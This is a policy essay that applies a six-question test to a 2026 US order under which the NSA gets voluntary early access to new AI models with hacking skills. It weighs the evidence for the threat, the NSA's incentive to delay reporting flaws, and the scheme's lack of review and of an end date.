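### A test for requests based on security

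The same six questions apply whether a company wants an exemption or the government wants more control:

1. What is the threat, and who or what would cause it?
2. What evidence is there, and has anyone without a stake in the answer checked it?
3. Why would this measure reduce the threat?
4. Would anything less drastic work nearly as well?
5. Who reviews the measure, and can they stop it?
6. When does it end?

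A request should fail if it has no answer to the last two questions, even when the threat is real, because nobody could correct a mistake in the answers to the first four. Here is how the test applies to the June order's arrangement, under which developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

It is fairly clear that a model very good at hacking could help criminals or foreign states break into computers before their owners can repair them. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those the order is meant to help. It is less clear that every model poses this threat. The NSA, which runs the classified tests, wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency could argue that it can't tell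 which models are dangerous until it has examined them. A brief screening of every model, with longer access only to those that crossed the threshold, would meet that need.

There is good public evidence for the threat. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking skill, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into real organisations' computers. But there is almost no public evidence that government testing helps. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance, as Forlini reports. The public does not know what the officials found or whether anyone fixed a flaw as a result. In the Fable case, Anthropic's later tests suggested that officials had reacted to a weakness that other models also had.

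Early access could reduce the threat by giving defenders a head start. Suppose a model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and suppliers can repair 15 a day. Suppliers could fix as many as 450 during a 30-day test if testers report each flaw as they find it, but none if testers wait until the end. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly the NSA passes on what it learns. The order also creates a clearing house at the Treasury to coordinate such repairs.

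The NSA has a reason to delay reporting software flaws, because it also attacks foreign computers and can use unrepaired flaws to do so. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Somebody stole its tool for exploiting that flaw, and attackers then used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Developers should therefore want a firm deadline for the NSA to report flaws to the companies that can fix them.

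Voluntary access is milder than a licence, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that it could become an expectation companies can't safely ignore. Tucker reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that developers were already offering the government safety ideas in the hope of keeping federal contracts. Putting CAISI in charge, with the NSA's help, would be milder still. It would protect the hospitals and banks about as well, and a company that declined would at least not be refusing a spy agency.

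The arrangement allows little review. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can examine the NSA's part in it, but the public can't see the rules. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that gives in to informal pressure may have no formal decision to challenge in court. The Cairo Review doubts that evaluation should stay classified as AI comes closer to improving itself, partly because the United States may then need an agreement with China.

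Each review can last up to 30 days, but the White House has not announced an end date for the programme. A president could cancel it at any time or let it continue indefinitely.

Early access therefore passes the first four questions, with some reservations about the NSA's role, and fails the last two. Congress could fix this by authorising the programme for two years under CAISSI and protecting the centre's director from dismissal over its findings. It could also require the government to publish the framework without the test questions, and to name the models it had examined and the partners it had chosen once each model was public. Before Congress voted on renewing the programme, an inspector general could report how many flaws the testers had found and how quickly they had told the suppliers.
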